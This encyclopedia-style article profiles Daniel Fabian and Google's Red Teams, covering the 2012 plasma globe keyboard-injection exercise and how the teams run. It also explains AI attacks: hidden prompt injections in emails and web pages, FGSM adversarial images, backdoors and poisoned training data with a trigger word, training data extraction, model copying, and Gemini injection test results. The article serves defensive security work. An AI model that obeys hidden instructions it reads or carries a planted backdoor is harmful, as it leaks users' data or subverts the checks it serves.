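# Daniel Fabian, head of Google's Red Teams: career and views on AI security

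## Who is Daniel Fabian, and how did he come to lead Google's Red Teams?

Daniel Fabian is a security engineer who heads Google's Red Teams, groups of hackers who attack the company with its permission to prepare its defenders for real intruders. He has worked in computer security since at least 2004, first for a consultancy in Vienna and then at Google, where he also started a separate team to attack products built on AI models. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team in the Era of Agentic Security* (2026), which he signed as head of the teams, he proposed that red teams build their own AI agents to carry out attacks.

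A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to simulate an attack on it by a chosen adversary, from the first step to the final goal. The blue team defends the organisation by detecting and responding to attacks. The colours come from American war games of the Cold War, in which blue stood for the United States and red for the Soviet Union (Fabian and Crisp, 2023, *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*).

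A penetration test is a commissioned search for security flaws in a given system, and is usually narrower than a red team exercise. A Google employee wrote System Overlord's *so you want a red team exercise* (2020) for colleagues who kept asking for the wrong one. Penetration testers list weaknesses and test which ones an attacker could exploit, mostly without considering who the attacker would be or what they would want. A red team has a specific goal, such as obtaining a set of data, and pursues only weaknesses that help it reach that goal. In 2020 Google's Red Team did no penetration tests, because they did not serve its mission. Android Authority's *Here are the craziest stories from the new Hacking Google documentary* (2022) nevertheless described the team's work as penetration testing.

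### From penetration testing to Google

Fabian began his career in penetration testing. According to The Org's *Daniel Fabian*, a profile on a website that collects company organisation charts, he took a bachelor's degree in computer and media security at the University of Applied Sciences in Hagenberg, Austria, and then led penetration testing projects as a consultant at SEC Consult. He later taught a course on the subject at Hagenberg. The profile is the only source for the degree and the teaching, and it gives no dates for either.

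His years at SEC Consult are much better documented. The security archive Packet Storm lists ten advisories (public notices of a security flaw) under his name and company address in *Files from Daniel Fabian*. One concerned a Motorola router that let an attacker log in without a username or password. Another concerned a function in the programming language PHP that was supposed to make commands safe to run but failed to do so on Windows. Six advisories date from 2004, the earliest from 30 March. Two more date from late 2005 and two from early 2010, the last from 23 February. It is unclear whether he spent the years between the 2005 and 2010 advisories at the company, in the classroom or both.

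One of the 2005 advisories covered a flaw in Snoopy, a small piece of PHP code that fetches web pages. In a message to the security mailing list Bugtraq, Fabian (2005) explained that he had found the flaw while reviewing the blogging software WordPress, whose news feed reader, MagpieRSS, used Snoopy. Another researcher, Florian Weimer, had asked whether a hostile server could reach the flaw by redirecting the request. Fabian confirmed that it could, admitted that he had not thought of this himself, and added that whoever ran a popular news feed could therefore break into a great many servers at once. He was already thinking much like a red team, by working out who could exploit a flaw in a minor component.

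The Org lists Fabian's first job at Google as information security engineer and a later one as technical lead of the vendor security team, which checks the companies that Google buys from. *Scalable vendor security reviews* (Weichselbaum and Fabian, 2016) describes that work. Fabian wrote the post with Lukas Weichselbaum, his co-author on a January 2010 advisory. Google was assessing hundreds of vendors a year, and to keep up it had automated the first round with questionnaires that adapt to the answers. The four questionnaires covered web applications, security and privacy programmes, infrastructure, and physical and data centre security. Google released them and the software behind them for anyone to use. The post confirms that Fabian worked on vendor security in 2016, but both men sign it as "Google Security", so The Org is again the only source for his role as technical lead.

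Fabian's red team and vendor security work overlapped, although the profile presents engineer, vendor security lead and red team manager as successive roles. He was taking part in red team attacks on Google by 2012, four years before he wrote about vendor questionnaires.

### Five entries, four titles

From 2023 on, his titles appear in documents he signed or in programmes of events where he spoke. He presented *AI red teaming tradecraft*, a set of slides by him, Brunner and colleagues, at the hacker conference DEF CON, where the organisers of the AI Village listed the talk as a keynote. Google Cloud listed him as a speaker in its programme for the 2025 RSA Conference, a large security trade event. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) is the most recent description of his teams' methods.

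| Date | Title | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Head of Google Red Teams | Fabian and Crisp |
| August 2023 | Leading Security, Privacy, and ML Red Teams | Brunner and colleagues |
| April 2025 | Principal Digital Arsonist | Google Cloud |
| March 2026 | Director, Red Teaming | Fabian and Rosenblatt |
| August 2026 | Head of Google Red Teams | Fabian |

Fabian was Head of Google Red Teams at both the start and the end of the period, with "Director" in between, so the order of his titles doesn't show a series of promotions. Some of the titles probably name a rank and others a job, and "Digital Arsonist" is plainly a joke. Nothing in the record shows when, or whether, Google promoted him.

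Descriptions of Fabian's role vary. According to The Org, he managed the security, privacy and machine learning (ML) red teams until November 2023. It now lists him as manager of the AI Red Team and "uber-TL" for red teaming, Google slang for a technical lead above other technical leads. In the Swiss Cyber Security Days Talk podcast *Google expert reveals*, the host introduces him as technical lead of Google's Red Team. But Stefan Friedli, who joined Google in 2019, is also "leading the red team today", according to the biography for his conference talk *Hacking Google*. Google has several red teams, so they probably have their own leads, with Fabian overseeing them.

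### Who started the Red Team

Fabian built Google's Red Team from the ground up, according to his speaker biography for the RSA Conference. Google's own account, *Meet the team responsible for hacking Google* (2022), does not name a founder. In this account, the team began in 2010 as a "20% project", Google's name for work that employees choose for themselves outside their daily duties. It proved useful, management took notice, and it grew into a regular part of security engineering that runs several exercises at once across continents. The account does not connect the team with the break-in that Google discovered in December 2009 and later attributed to China, although the timing suggests a possible link.

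Both accounts could be true, since one person could have started the team as a side project and another turned it into a department. But the evidence better supports Fabian as the one who turned it into a department. His last advisory for SEC Consult came out on 23 February 2010. If he still worked there then, he was not at Google when the year began, though he could have arrived in time for the team's first months. Advisories often appear well after the work behind them, so he may have left SEC Consult earlier. By 2012 he was running exercises at Google, and his partner in one of them remembers it as a side project, which fits a team whose members still did this work in their spare time. In the Bern interview, Fabian says he started the AI Red Team but makes no similar claim about the older team, though the host did not ask him about that.

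Speakers usually write their own conference biographies, and company histories often leave individuals out. Fabian can safely be described as an early member who went on to build and lead the teams, but the claim that he founded the first one, alone or with others, rests on his biography.

### The plasma globe exercise

The best documented exercise of those early years, which Fabian ran with the security researcher Michał Zalewski in 2012, involved a plasma globe, a kind of desk toy. Fabian describes it in the third episode of *Hacking Google*, a six-part documentary series that the company released in October 2022. Zalewski published his own account, *The Google plasma globe affair of 2012*, shortly after the series came out, and the technology site Hackaday was discussing it by 10 October.

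A plasma globe is a glass ball with small purple lightning bolts moving inside. Zalewski bought five USB-powered globes, replaced their power-only cables with ones that could also carry data, and hid a small chip near the end of each cable. When someone plugged in a globe, the computer recognized it as a keyboard. After a while, the globe began sending keystrokes that made the computer download and install the attackers' software.

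The globe posed as a keyboard because people did not yet suspect keyboards, though they already distrusted unknown memory sticks and worried about chargers that might copy files from a phone. A computer accepts a new keyboard without requiring the user to install anything or click through a warning, and the security software that companies used in 2012 did little to check such accessories. According to Zalewski, crude demonstrations of the trick had appeared in 2011, but it did not become widely known until about 2014. A globe was chosen partly because people would leave it plugged in, and the device waited five to ten minutes before doing anything, to avoid suspicion.

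The recipients were employees who had just completed five years at Google. Fabian and Zalewski found them on LinkedIn, wrapped the globes as anniversary presents and posted them to the company's headquarters, where the internal mail delivered them to the right desks. When some of the recipients plugged them in, the red team gained remote control of their machines. It then used further infections to reach the project behind Google Glass, the company's smart glasses, according to Android Authority's report on the documentary.

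Most of the engineering went into typing speed. A computer checks a keyboard for key presses at fixed intervals, normally 125 times a second. At one character per check, 100 characters take 0.8 seconds, long enough that the victim may well see text racing across the screen. Fabian and Zalewski had the globe request the fastest permitted rate, 1,000 checks a second, which cuts the time to 0.1 seconds.

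They also sent up to six keys in each answer, the most it can hold. That should have made the typing six times faster again, but Apple's computers read the keys in each answer in numerical order, not the order the globe had sent them. The two men had to rework the text so that the order mattered as little as possible. The delivery ended up taking around 100 milliseconds, a flash on the screen. It also had to work on Windows, Mac and Linux machines, because they refused to use inside knowledge of who had which computer to pick victims.

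Zalewski says that Google's video gets some small details wrong but doesn't list them. His account differs little from what Fabian told the Swiss Cyber Security Days Talk. Fabian speaks of 150 characters in about a tenth of a second, which the batches of six make possible. He presents the exercise as the red team's work, while Zalewski calls it a side project of the two of them. Android Authority says the team offered the globes to employees around the campus, but Fabian says they arrived by post. These differences are minor. The outcome is the only important part without a second witness. Zalewski confirms that the attack worked but leaves the rest of the story to the video, so the route to Google Glass depends on a film Google made about itself.

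### How an exercise runs

The team starts an exercise by inventing an attacker. It uses threat intelligence, meaning knowledge of who real attackers are, what they want and how they work, to choose his motives, goals and abilities, and keeps to that profile throughout. He may work for a foreign state or a criminal group, or he may be a rogue employee. According to System Overlord, colleagues who request an exercise get a list of questions that also help define the attacker. These include whether he would use an unknown software flaw on this target or settle for ordinary phishing, and which other products might lead him to the same goal.

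Fabian likes to stress that state hackers are ordinary people. In Bern, he said that they have nine-to-five jobs, bosses and performance reviews, and therefore look for the easiest way to reach their goals. The Red Team does the same, so if it can steal a database's backups, it may never attack the service that produced the data.

Taking the easiest route makes an exercise realistic but limits what it can find. The team misses flaws that lie elsewhere, and if it gets in through the backups, it learns almost nothing about the service itself. System Overlord therefore advises colleagues to have a security review first, in which reviewers with full access to the source code look for as many weaknesses as they can.

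The attack has four stages. The team first gathers information about the target from the internet, such as the LinkedIn anniversaries. It then gets in by phishing or exploiting a flaw, moves laterally from one compromised machine or account to the next, and finally takes what it was after, whether real or simulated.

Fabian's rough impression is that 5% of individual hacking attempts succeed, or 10% at the very most. A red team exercise can still reach its goal after dozens of failed attempts. He says each failure teaches the team something about the system and suggests what to try next.

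When the team finds a flaw, it has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to gain a new ability, such as reading data that was previously out of reach. Fabian compares this to any other software development, with a lot of testing and debugging. The team then waits for somebody to click on a link, and when somebody does, the exploit may turn out to have a bug.

The red team keeps a detailed log of its actions throughout each exercise. Google runs many exercises at once, and defenders on the blue team who spent days chasing a colleague would not be hunting real intruders. Google explains that in exercises that test detection, the defenders can therefore check the log at any time to rule out an outside attacker. Other exercises test the whole response, from noticing the intruder to isolating and removing them.

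Afterwards the two teams compare the log with what the blue team detected to see what it missed. The red team writes a narrative of the attack for the people concerned and reports any new weakness to the product team responsible. Fabian says the two teams put pressure on each other, because the defenders have to learn to detect every attack his team has used, and his team has to find quieter ways in as the defenders improve. This is a plausible account of how both get better, but it comes from Google's own staff, none of whom has given a figure for how often the blue team catches the red team.

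### The rules of engagement

Permission and a written set of limits, which Google calls the rules of engagement, separate all this from a crime. Everyone who joins the team has to read the rules. Fabian and Rosenblatt say the most important one is that no exercise may have access to real customer data, because the team exists to protect users' privacy. If the team finds a flaw that would open customers' accounts, it takes steps to avoid getting in that way and instead attacks accounts created for the purpose.

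Such an account is useful only if it looks real to the defenders, who use details like where it was opened to judge whether an attack is genuine. When the team plays an attacker whose victim lives in a certain country, it asks someone to open the account from an internet address there.

The team may attack only systems, services and devices that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages. The sources don't give a reason, but presumably Alphabet can't authorize break-ins to anyone else's. The team also may not crash or damage anything. Because the systems it attacks are in daily use, it tests each exploit for harmful side effects before running it.

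The rules also forbid the team to threaten, coerce or bribe anyone or to use physical force. Android Authority noted that this includes chloroforming guards. Fabian's reason is that the targets are colleagues who want the company to be secure as much as he does, and he doesn't want to make enemies of them. The team may deceive people, because phishing and the anniversary presents depend on it.

The rules also require the log for reasons beyond the comparison with the blue team. It gives Google a trail to audit if something goes wrong with live systems or data, and it protects the red teamers by showing exactly what they did and did not do. Senior engineers oversee every exercise. Google concedes that these precautions can make the exercises less realistic, since real intruders don't document their actions for their victims or stay within the law. The bans on force and bribery also limit what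 the exercises can test. The Red Team can play a malicious insider, but it cannot find out which Google employees would take money to become one.

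## Why did Google create a separate AI Red Team?

Google's existing Red Team lacked the expertise to attack machine learning systems, Fabian said in an August 2023 interview with Help Net Security, *Google’s AI Red Team*. Such attacks require a detailed understanding of how models work, which was not the older team's focus. Few people can both break into a network and poison a model (tamper with its training data to change its behaviour), so Fabian, who led both teams, paired people who had one skill with people who had the other.

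Fabian said at the Swiss Cyber Security Days Talk in Bern that he is "not an AI expert" and that regular security engineers find AI systems daunting to attack, so he made sure that others on the team had that expertise. One of them, Thomas Brunner, had researched attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see.

The work also differs from a traditional exercise, in which hackers who spot a possible flaw can usually start exploiting it right away. The AI Red Team often has to find out first whether a theoretical attack works in practice. Fabian and Crisp point out that researchers have published hundreds of papers on attacking AI, but that the research is often done under laboratory conditions and some of the attacks fail against real products. Others do little harm to a model on its own but could be catastrophic once the model is part of a product with access to sensitive data.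 One of the team's main jobs is to adapt this research to Google's products.

The AI Red Team also has fewer real attackers to imitate than the older team does. According to ZDNET's *Hacking AI?*, Fabian told the technology site The Register that there was little threat intelligence on attacks against machine learning, so his team tried to anticipate what attackers would do next. In March 2026, Fabian and Rosenblatt still described real attacks on AI as rare. The AI Red Team therefore has to rely more on its own judgement, and it may prepare Google for attacks that nobody attempts.

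Fabian has since played down the need for specialists. He and Rosenblatt call an attacker's mindset the most critical asset and note that many attacks don't require a doctorate. Their example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. But Fabian told The Register that planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, takes a lot of machine learning expertise.

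Whether a red team needs AI specialists depends on what it is testing. In their 2023 slides for DEF CON, Brunner and colleagues suggested that a classic red team may be enough for the interfaces through which other software uses a model. For products with a model built in, they recommended combining classic red teaming, AI red teaming and narrower tests of the model. Fabian's original argument is stronger for attacks that alter the model or its training data than for attacks that only feed it text.

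### When the team began

The AI Red Team probably began in early 2022, more than a year before Google announced it. Fabian published the first information about it in *Google's AI Red Team* on 19 July 2023. Some journalists treated the announcement as the team's founding, as in Security Boulevard's *Google Launches Red Team to Secure AI Systems Against Attacks* (2023). A September 2023 Forbes article, which the blog tn-forecast reposted as *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers* (2023), also called the team "new".

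The earlier date comes from ZDNET, which drew on the Register interview and reported that Google had created the team "about a year and a half ago". A profile of Fabian on Mesh, a contact management service, uses almost the same words, probably taken from the same interview, but it is undated, so counting back from the day you read it gives the wrong year. The interview took place no later than 11 August 2023, when Tech Newsday published an article based on it, *Google’s AI Red Team fights against machine learning attacks*. Eighteen months before that is February 2022, well before ChatGPT's release that November. If this is right, Google did not create the team in response to the chatbot boom.

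Fabian's talk at the 2025 RSA Conference seems to point to a later start. Metacast's *EP230 AI Red Teaming* (2025), the notes to a podcast episode with him, describes the talk as covering lessons from "two years of AI red teaming at Google", which would mean since spring 2023. But the team may have existed before the period those lessons came from. Fabian may also have been counting from about the time of the public announcement.

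A caption in the July 2023 report refers readers to the third episode of *Hacking Google*, released in October 2022, to meet the "dedicated AI Red Team". The caption is probably a mistake, because that episode shows the older team's plasma globe exercise, and Fabian wrote in his post that Google had published nothing about the AI Red Team before July 2023.

The best estimate for when Google created the AI Red Team is early 2022, but that date comes from ZDNET's paraphrase of Fabian, not a direct quotation. It is also unclear whether Google set up a full team then or a few people started the work before the company gave them a name and a budget.

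### The July 2023 report and the team's goals

Fabian wrote the report, *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI Systems*, with Jacob Crisp, Google's global head of strategic response. Google released it at the Aspen Security Forum, according to *The Prompt*, an interview by Google Cloud's security chief with a colleague (Venables, 2023). The report is a little over 20 pages long and mostly describes six types of attack, with invented examples, followed by lessons from the team's exercises.

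The report was meant to support the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), which Google had introduced a month earlier. SAIF is a set of six broad recommendations for protecting AI systems, such as extending existing security measures to them and automating defences. It borrows heavily from ordinary software security. Fabian and Crisp expected most attacks on AI systems to be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats, and the AI Red Team exists mainly to deal with less familiar attacks. The report is partly a practical guide and partly promotion, since it ends with a call for other organisations to help advance SAIF.

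Fabian and Crisp give the team four goals:

- Assess what simulated attacks would do to users and products, and find ways to make both more resilient.
- Test new AI features for detecting and preventing attacks, and look for ways around them.
- Use the results to help defenders notice attacks earlier, and give them practice in responding.
- Make developers aware of the risks of using AI in their products, and argue for spending on security where it is needed.

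The last goal is persuasion. Fabian told Help Net Security that engaging stories about attacks bring more attention and investment to the safety of machine learning. Some of the weaknesses his team finds have no simple fix, so Google's researchers have to look for new defences, which takes time and money.

A month after the report, Brunner and colleagues gave a talk at DEF CON that described four roles for such a team. As an adversary, it simulates real attackers to find gaps before they do. As a sparring partner, it tests how well the defenders detect and respond to an attack. As a storyteller, it uses the story of an exercise to show what the attack would mean for the business. As a data provider, it collects data across exercises to show how well defences work.

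The first three roles closely match the report's goals, but the fourth is new. Records from many exercises could show whether Google's defences are improving, whereas a single exercise shows only that one attack worked once. However, the slides mention only "qualitative data" and don't include any.

### Red teaming and adversarial testing

Fabian and Crisp distinguish red teaming from adversarial testing, which means trying individual attacks on one part of a system. Adversarial testing of a language model usually means looking for prompts that produce unwanted answers. They acknowledge that others use the terms differently.

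The DEF CON slides give an example of each. An adversarial tester might prompt a model to see whether it produces toxic or biased text. A red team might play a criminal group that uses coordinated attacks to get past a machine learning system designed to stop abuse. Toxic output counts as a problem for the tester even if no one would gain from it, but the red team succeeds only if it achieves the criminals' goal, which may not require any offensive output.

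The distinction also determines who does the work. Fabian and Crisp want the engineers who build a product to do the adversarial testing, much of it automated, and the red team to supplement that testing. This makes sense because the red team is a small group of specialists, who would otherwise spend their time on prompts that a developer or a program could try.

Monica Carranza and Chang Mou, not Fabian, gave Google's talk at DEF CON in 2025, according to *DEF CON 33*, a set of notes by Bozdemir, a researcher at the security company HackerOne. The talk used three tiers: adversarial testing, adversarial simulation and capabilities testing. The first two match the distinction in the 2023 report, where "adversarial simulation" is another name for red teaming. Fabian's colleagues were evidently still using that distinction two years later, but the notes don't connect him with the third tier.

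Bozdemir also reports that the team had worked with Hack The Box, a company that trains hackers, on a course for future AI red teamers. Fabian said in 2023 that people with both sets of skills were hard to find, and the course may eventually make them less rare.

### A fictional joint exercise

Fabian told Help Net Security that he could not discuss specific exercises, but he gave a hypothetical example of how his two teams work together. The security team compromises an employee with an attack like the plasma globes and gains access to Google's internal systems. The AI Red Team then uses that access to put a backdoor into a model.

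The AI Red Team needs the security team because it usually can't plant a backdoor in a model from outside. It has to change the model itself, for example by training it further, and only an insider or a successful intruder has the access to do that. There may be several other machines and accounts between an employee's computer and the model, and the security team knows how to move through them.

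The specialists take over once the attack reaches the model. Fabian and Crisp give the example of an abuse-detection model with a backdoor, which labels anything containing the trigger as safe, even content it would normally flag. The backdoor has to leave the model's other answers mostly unchanged, or its owners may notice it.

Neither team could test all of this alone. Security hackers might reach the model but not know how to corrupt it without being noticed. AI specialists with their own copy could show that a backdoor works, but not that an intruder could install one at Google. A joint exercise also gives the defenders two chances to catch the attack, first on the employee's computer and then at the model.

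Fabian doesn't say what happens to the model in this example afterwards. The rules of engagement forbid the team to damage anything, and a backdoor in a model that people are using could affect real decisions. Presumably the team works on a copy or makes sure that nobody else can set off the trigger.

Real attackers would not necessarily follow this order. Fabian and Rosenblatt note that intruders ignore the boundaries between a company's departments and use whatever works. The easiest way in will sometimes be an attack on an AI system and sometimes a conventional exploit. This is a good argument for having both teams under one manager.

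### Google's other red teams

Several other groups at Google also attack its AI systems, and their names are easy to confuse. Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory, has a combined red and blue team called ReBl. Mikel Rodriguez, who had previously helped lead AI red teams for the US Department of Defense, led it in 2023. He presented the DEF CON slides with Fabian, Brunner and Sarah Hodkinson, a manager of AI safety and security programmes. Indiana University's *Emerging challenges in securing frontier AI systems* (2024) calls Rodriguez the leader of "the AI Red Team at Google DeepMind", which is a different team from Fabian's.

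The Content Adversarial Red Team (CART) belongs to Trust and Safety, the part of Google that deals with harmful content and abuse. According to a Google job notice, CART looks for harmful content, harmful interactions with AI agents and a lack of neutrality, and works with other red teams that focus on privacy and security. In another notice, Google describes CART's method as "persona-based adversarial testing". By Fabian's definitions, much of CART's work may therefore be adversarial testing rather than red teaming.

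The Forbes article blurred this distinction when it described Fabian's team as testing products such as Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, for offensive content. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) distinguishes security-focused red teaming, which simulates real attacks, from content-focused red teaming, which looks for problems in what the systems produce. The division is not strict, since Fabian's team can also report privacy problems and abuse. In his 2023 post on Google's blog, he listed Trust and Safety's red teaming and DeepMind's research among the sources his team draws on.

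According to Google's *Responsibility & Safety*, an internal Gemini team also constantly runs automated attacks on Gemini models to find security weaknesses, which has made the models much better at resisting indirect prompt injection. Because this improvement is the Gemini team's work, it is not evidence of what Fabian's team has achieved.

### What outsiders can't check

The AI Red Team shares its exercises and their results with the defenders, the owners of the systems it attacked and Google's leadership, but Google does not publish them. In the 2023 report, Fabian and Crisp call the early signs "highly successful" and write that the exercises helped anticipate some attacks that later appeared, but they don't identify the exercises or the attacks. Fabian told Help Net Security that Google does not launch a feature if it can't do so safely, but he gave no example of one his team had stopped.

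Jessica Ji and Evelyn Yee criticised this kind of secrecy at DEF CON in 2025, though they did not single out Google. They presented work from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to Bozdemir, they showed that two red teams can deliver completely different results, depending on which attackers they imitate, how skilled their testers are and how much access they have. They warned that without transparent reports in a common format, the results risk becoming isolated anecdotes of little use to policymakers.

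Google has good reason to keep some results secret, because a detailed account of a weakness that it can't yet fix would help real attackers. But this doesn't explain why it publishes so little about the team's work in general. The AI Track's *Google Publishes 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* says that CART ran more than 350 exercises in 2025. Google could publish a similar figure for Fabian's team, and the share of the team's exercises that defenders detected, without revealing any weaknesses.

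Fabian and Crisp warn against relying too much on red teaming. They call it "only one tool in the SAIF toolbox" and say that companies also need penetration tests, security audits, quality assurance and other safeguards. In the Forbes article, the security expert Bruce Schneier said that nobody can ever claim a computer system is secure, only that they tried to break it and failed. Google's customers don't know what the AI Red Team tried or how often it failed to break in.

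## How does he think AI systems can be attacked and defended?

In the 2023 report, Fabian and Crisp describe six types of attack that the AI Red Team uses and that they consider the most relevant and realistic for real attackers. Fabian and Rosenblatt named the same six in March 2026.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What he gains |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attack | Text that ends up in the model's prompt | An answer or action of his choice |
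| Adversarial example | An image, recording or other input | A wrong classification |
| Backdoor | The model, or the file that holds it | A hidden response to a trigger, or code running on a victim's computer |
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | Usually a hidden response to a trigger |
| Training data extraction | Only his own queries | Secrets that the model memorised |
| Exfiltration | Queries, or a foothold in the owner's network | A copy of the model |

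### Hidden text and altered photos

In one of the report's invented cases, an email service uses a general-purpose language model to classify each email as phishing or legitimate, and warns users about phishing. A criminal who suspects this adds a paragraph to his email, in white letters on a white background, telling the model to classify the email as legitimate. The victim can't see the paragraph, but the model processes it. If the model treats it as an instruction, the email arrives without a warning. The criminal doesn't need to know how the filter works, and he loses nothing if the trick fails.

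The trick can work because the service's question and the criminal's email reach the model as one piece of text. In his Swiss Cyber Security Days talk, Fabian explained that a model can't distinguish what the user wrote from less trustworthy material from databases, tools or strangers. His example was an AI agent that handles email and finds a hidden instruction to forward all future messages to the attacker.

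Adversarial examples are also inputs, but they exploit errors in how a model recognises patterns. Fabian and Crisp imagine a website that compares users' photos with a list of celebrities and displays the matches in a gallery. An attacker with an open-source copy of the model applies the fast gradient sign method, which calculates for every pixel whether raising or lowering its value slightly would push the model towards the wrong answer, and then changes each pixel accordingly. The result looks to a person like his photo with some noise, but the website identifies him as a celebrity. An attacker without a copy can do the calculation on a similar model and try the results until one works. In another of their cases, someone uses this method to get forbidden photos past a social network's safety filter.

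### One trigger word, two routes

In the report's example of an essay grader, a backdoor and poisoned data can lead to the same result. Developers have fine-tuned a model, or trained it further, to grade students' essays. They have protected it against prompt injection but forgotten to restrict access to the model itself. A student finds the model and trains it for a few more rounds so that it gives the best grade to any essay containing the word "Serendipity".

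In the other version, the student gets access to the training data instead of the model and inserts "Serendipity" into all the essays with the best grade. When the developers train the model on this data, it learns to associate the word with good work. Restricting access to the model would have stopped the backdoor but not the poisoning. The poisoning is also harder to discover afterwards, because the developers have no clean version of the model for comparison.

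A backdoored model can also harm the person who runs it. Many model file formats are essentially code, so an attacker can publish a model that supposedly rates the beauty of photos on your hard drive but installs malware when you load it.

Attackers can sometimes poison a model's training data without breaking into a system. Fabian and Crisp describe an attacker who wants a model to give favorable answers about a certain politician. The attacker buys expired web domains that used to carry articles about the politician, fills them with praise and waits for an AI company to collect the pages. Citing research from that year, Fabian and Crisp wrote that controlling 0.01% of a dataset could be enough, so an attacker would not need many resources.

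Newer experiments suggest that an attacker may need even less. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that models process). The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it.

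The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens. Controlling 0.01% of them would take some 15,000 documents of the length used in the experiment, about 60 times as many, yet 250 were enough. The largest models also saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which did not weaken the attack. Measuring poisoned data as a percentage of the dataset is therefore misleading, since it implies that poisoning gets harder as datasets grow. Souly and colleagues argue that it gets easier, because a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to put the same number of documents.

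Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, however, and the researchers leave open whether subtler ones, such as flattering a politician, would take more documents. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Fabian was probably right that poisoning takes little effort, but the researchers did not carry out a complete attack on a finished product.

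### Stealing secrets and copying models

Training data extraction exploits models' tendency to memorise text. The report cites a study in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had a language model generate a large amount of text and then estimated which passages came from its training data. They recovered the names, addresses, and phone and fax numbers of several people. Fabian and Crisp add an invented case in which a company trains an autocomplete feature on its users' emails. An attacker types the start of a sentence about why John Doe has been missing a lot of work, and the model completes it by mentioning his job interviews, which he had told only friends about.

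An attacker can exfiltrate a model using ordinary hacking methods. He might phish an engineer at a rival company, move laterally to a colleague with access to the model and copy the file. He can also imitate the model without breaking in. In the report's example, he offers a copycat service, passes each new query from his unwitting customers to the original model and stores the answer. Once he has enough pairs of queries and answers, he trains his own model on them.

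SecurityBrief reported in September 2026 that Google regularly faces coordinated campaigns to copy its models' behaviour, some with more than 100 million prompts. The attackers used proxies, compromised credentials and fraudulent accounts to hide where the prompts came from.

### Persuading a model

Fabian has come to see attacks on AI as closer to social engineering, the manipulation of people, than to traditional exploits. A traditional exploit is reproducible because software that follows the same steps fails in the same way. A model's behaviour is probabilistic, so an attacker can keep probing until it starts to go wrong, looking for a way to persuade the model rather than a flaw in the code. Fabian and Rosenblatt call this one of the team's most counterintuitive lessons. Fabian may have reached this view by June 2025, when he was asked for his most counterintuitive findings on the Cloud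 Security Podcast by Google (2025), in an episode that their article draws on.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), published six days before Fabian's article, makes the same comparison. It includes an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT, written like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring. Among routine tasks, the email says that the assistant is fully authorised to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would probably miss this email, because detecting it is about as hard as detecting a lie.

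Google DeepMind's tests support the comparison. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini access to simulated users' data and hid instructions in the material it retrieved. The instructions were meant to make Gemini send the user's passport number to the attacker, by email or in a calendar event. Two automated methods, TAP and Actor-Critic, generated instructions in ordinary language, while Beam Search added strings of random tokens. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore such instructions, and the researchers made new attacks on it. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

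| Method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training stopped almost all the attacks that used random tokens, which no human would fall for, but many of the attacks in ordinary language still worked. Persuasion may therefore matter more as models improve. But an attacker can practice on the same model thousands of times, which a con artist can't do with an employee. TAP needed roughly 2,000 to 4,000 queries to find its best wording, and an effective attack on one version of Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

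Fabian maintains that many attacks require no advanced mathematics, which makes sense if attackers mainly have to persuade. Anyone who can write a plausible email can attempt such an attack, though practice helps. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition with 464 participants of varying experience, and a few skilled ones had a disproportionate influence on the results.

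### Why the product matters more than the model

Fabian and Rosenblatt argue that a model on its own is usually a poor target, unless the attacker wants to steal its weights, the numbers that training produces. They think the vast majority of security problems appear only once a product gives the model sensitive data and the ability to act. The phishing filter can only mislabel an email, but an agent with the same weakness could forward the whole inbox. They also mention agents that can unlock a front door.

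OpenAI describes the same idea as an attacker needing both a source, such as a web page that the agent reads, and a sink, such as the ability to send information to a stranger. Attackers have begun to look for this combination. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text designed to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A chatbot that can't make payments lacks the sink this attack needs.

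Theft of weights is not the only exception, though. An attacker can extract memorised secrets from a model that has no tools, and the campaigns against Google's models copied the models' behaviour without stealing the weights. Fabian and Rosenblatt also give no count of incidents to support "vast majority".

Malicious prompt injections on the open web still look fairly primitive. Google scanned an archive of public web pages and found 32% more of them in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected organised tooling. Malicious injections are hard to count because, as Google explains, many of the injections a scan finds are examples in research papers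 and articles about the problem.

### Defences, and what they can't fix

Most of the defences in the 2023 report come from ordinary security. Fabian and Crisp want companies to restrict access to their models, check inputs and outputs, and protect models and training data as carefully as they protect the software they depend on. They expect defenders to detect many attacks on AI in the same way as traditional attacks. They also recommend that a red team try each new technique on systems it has tested before.

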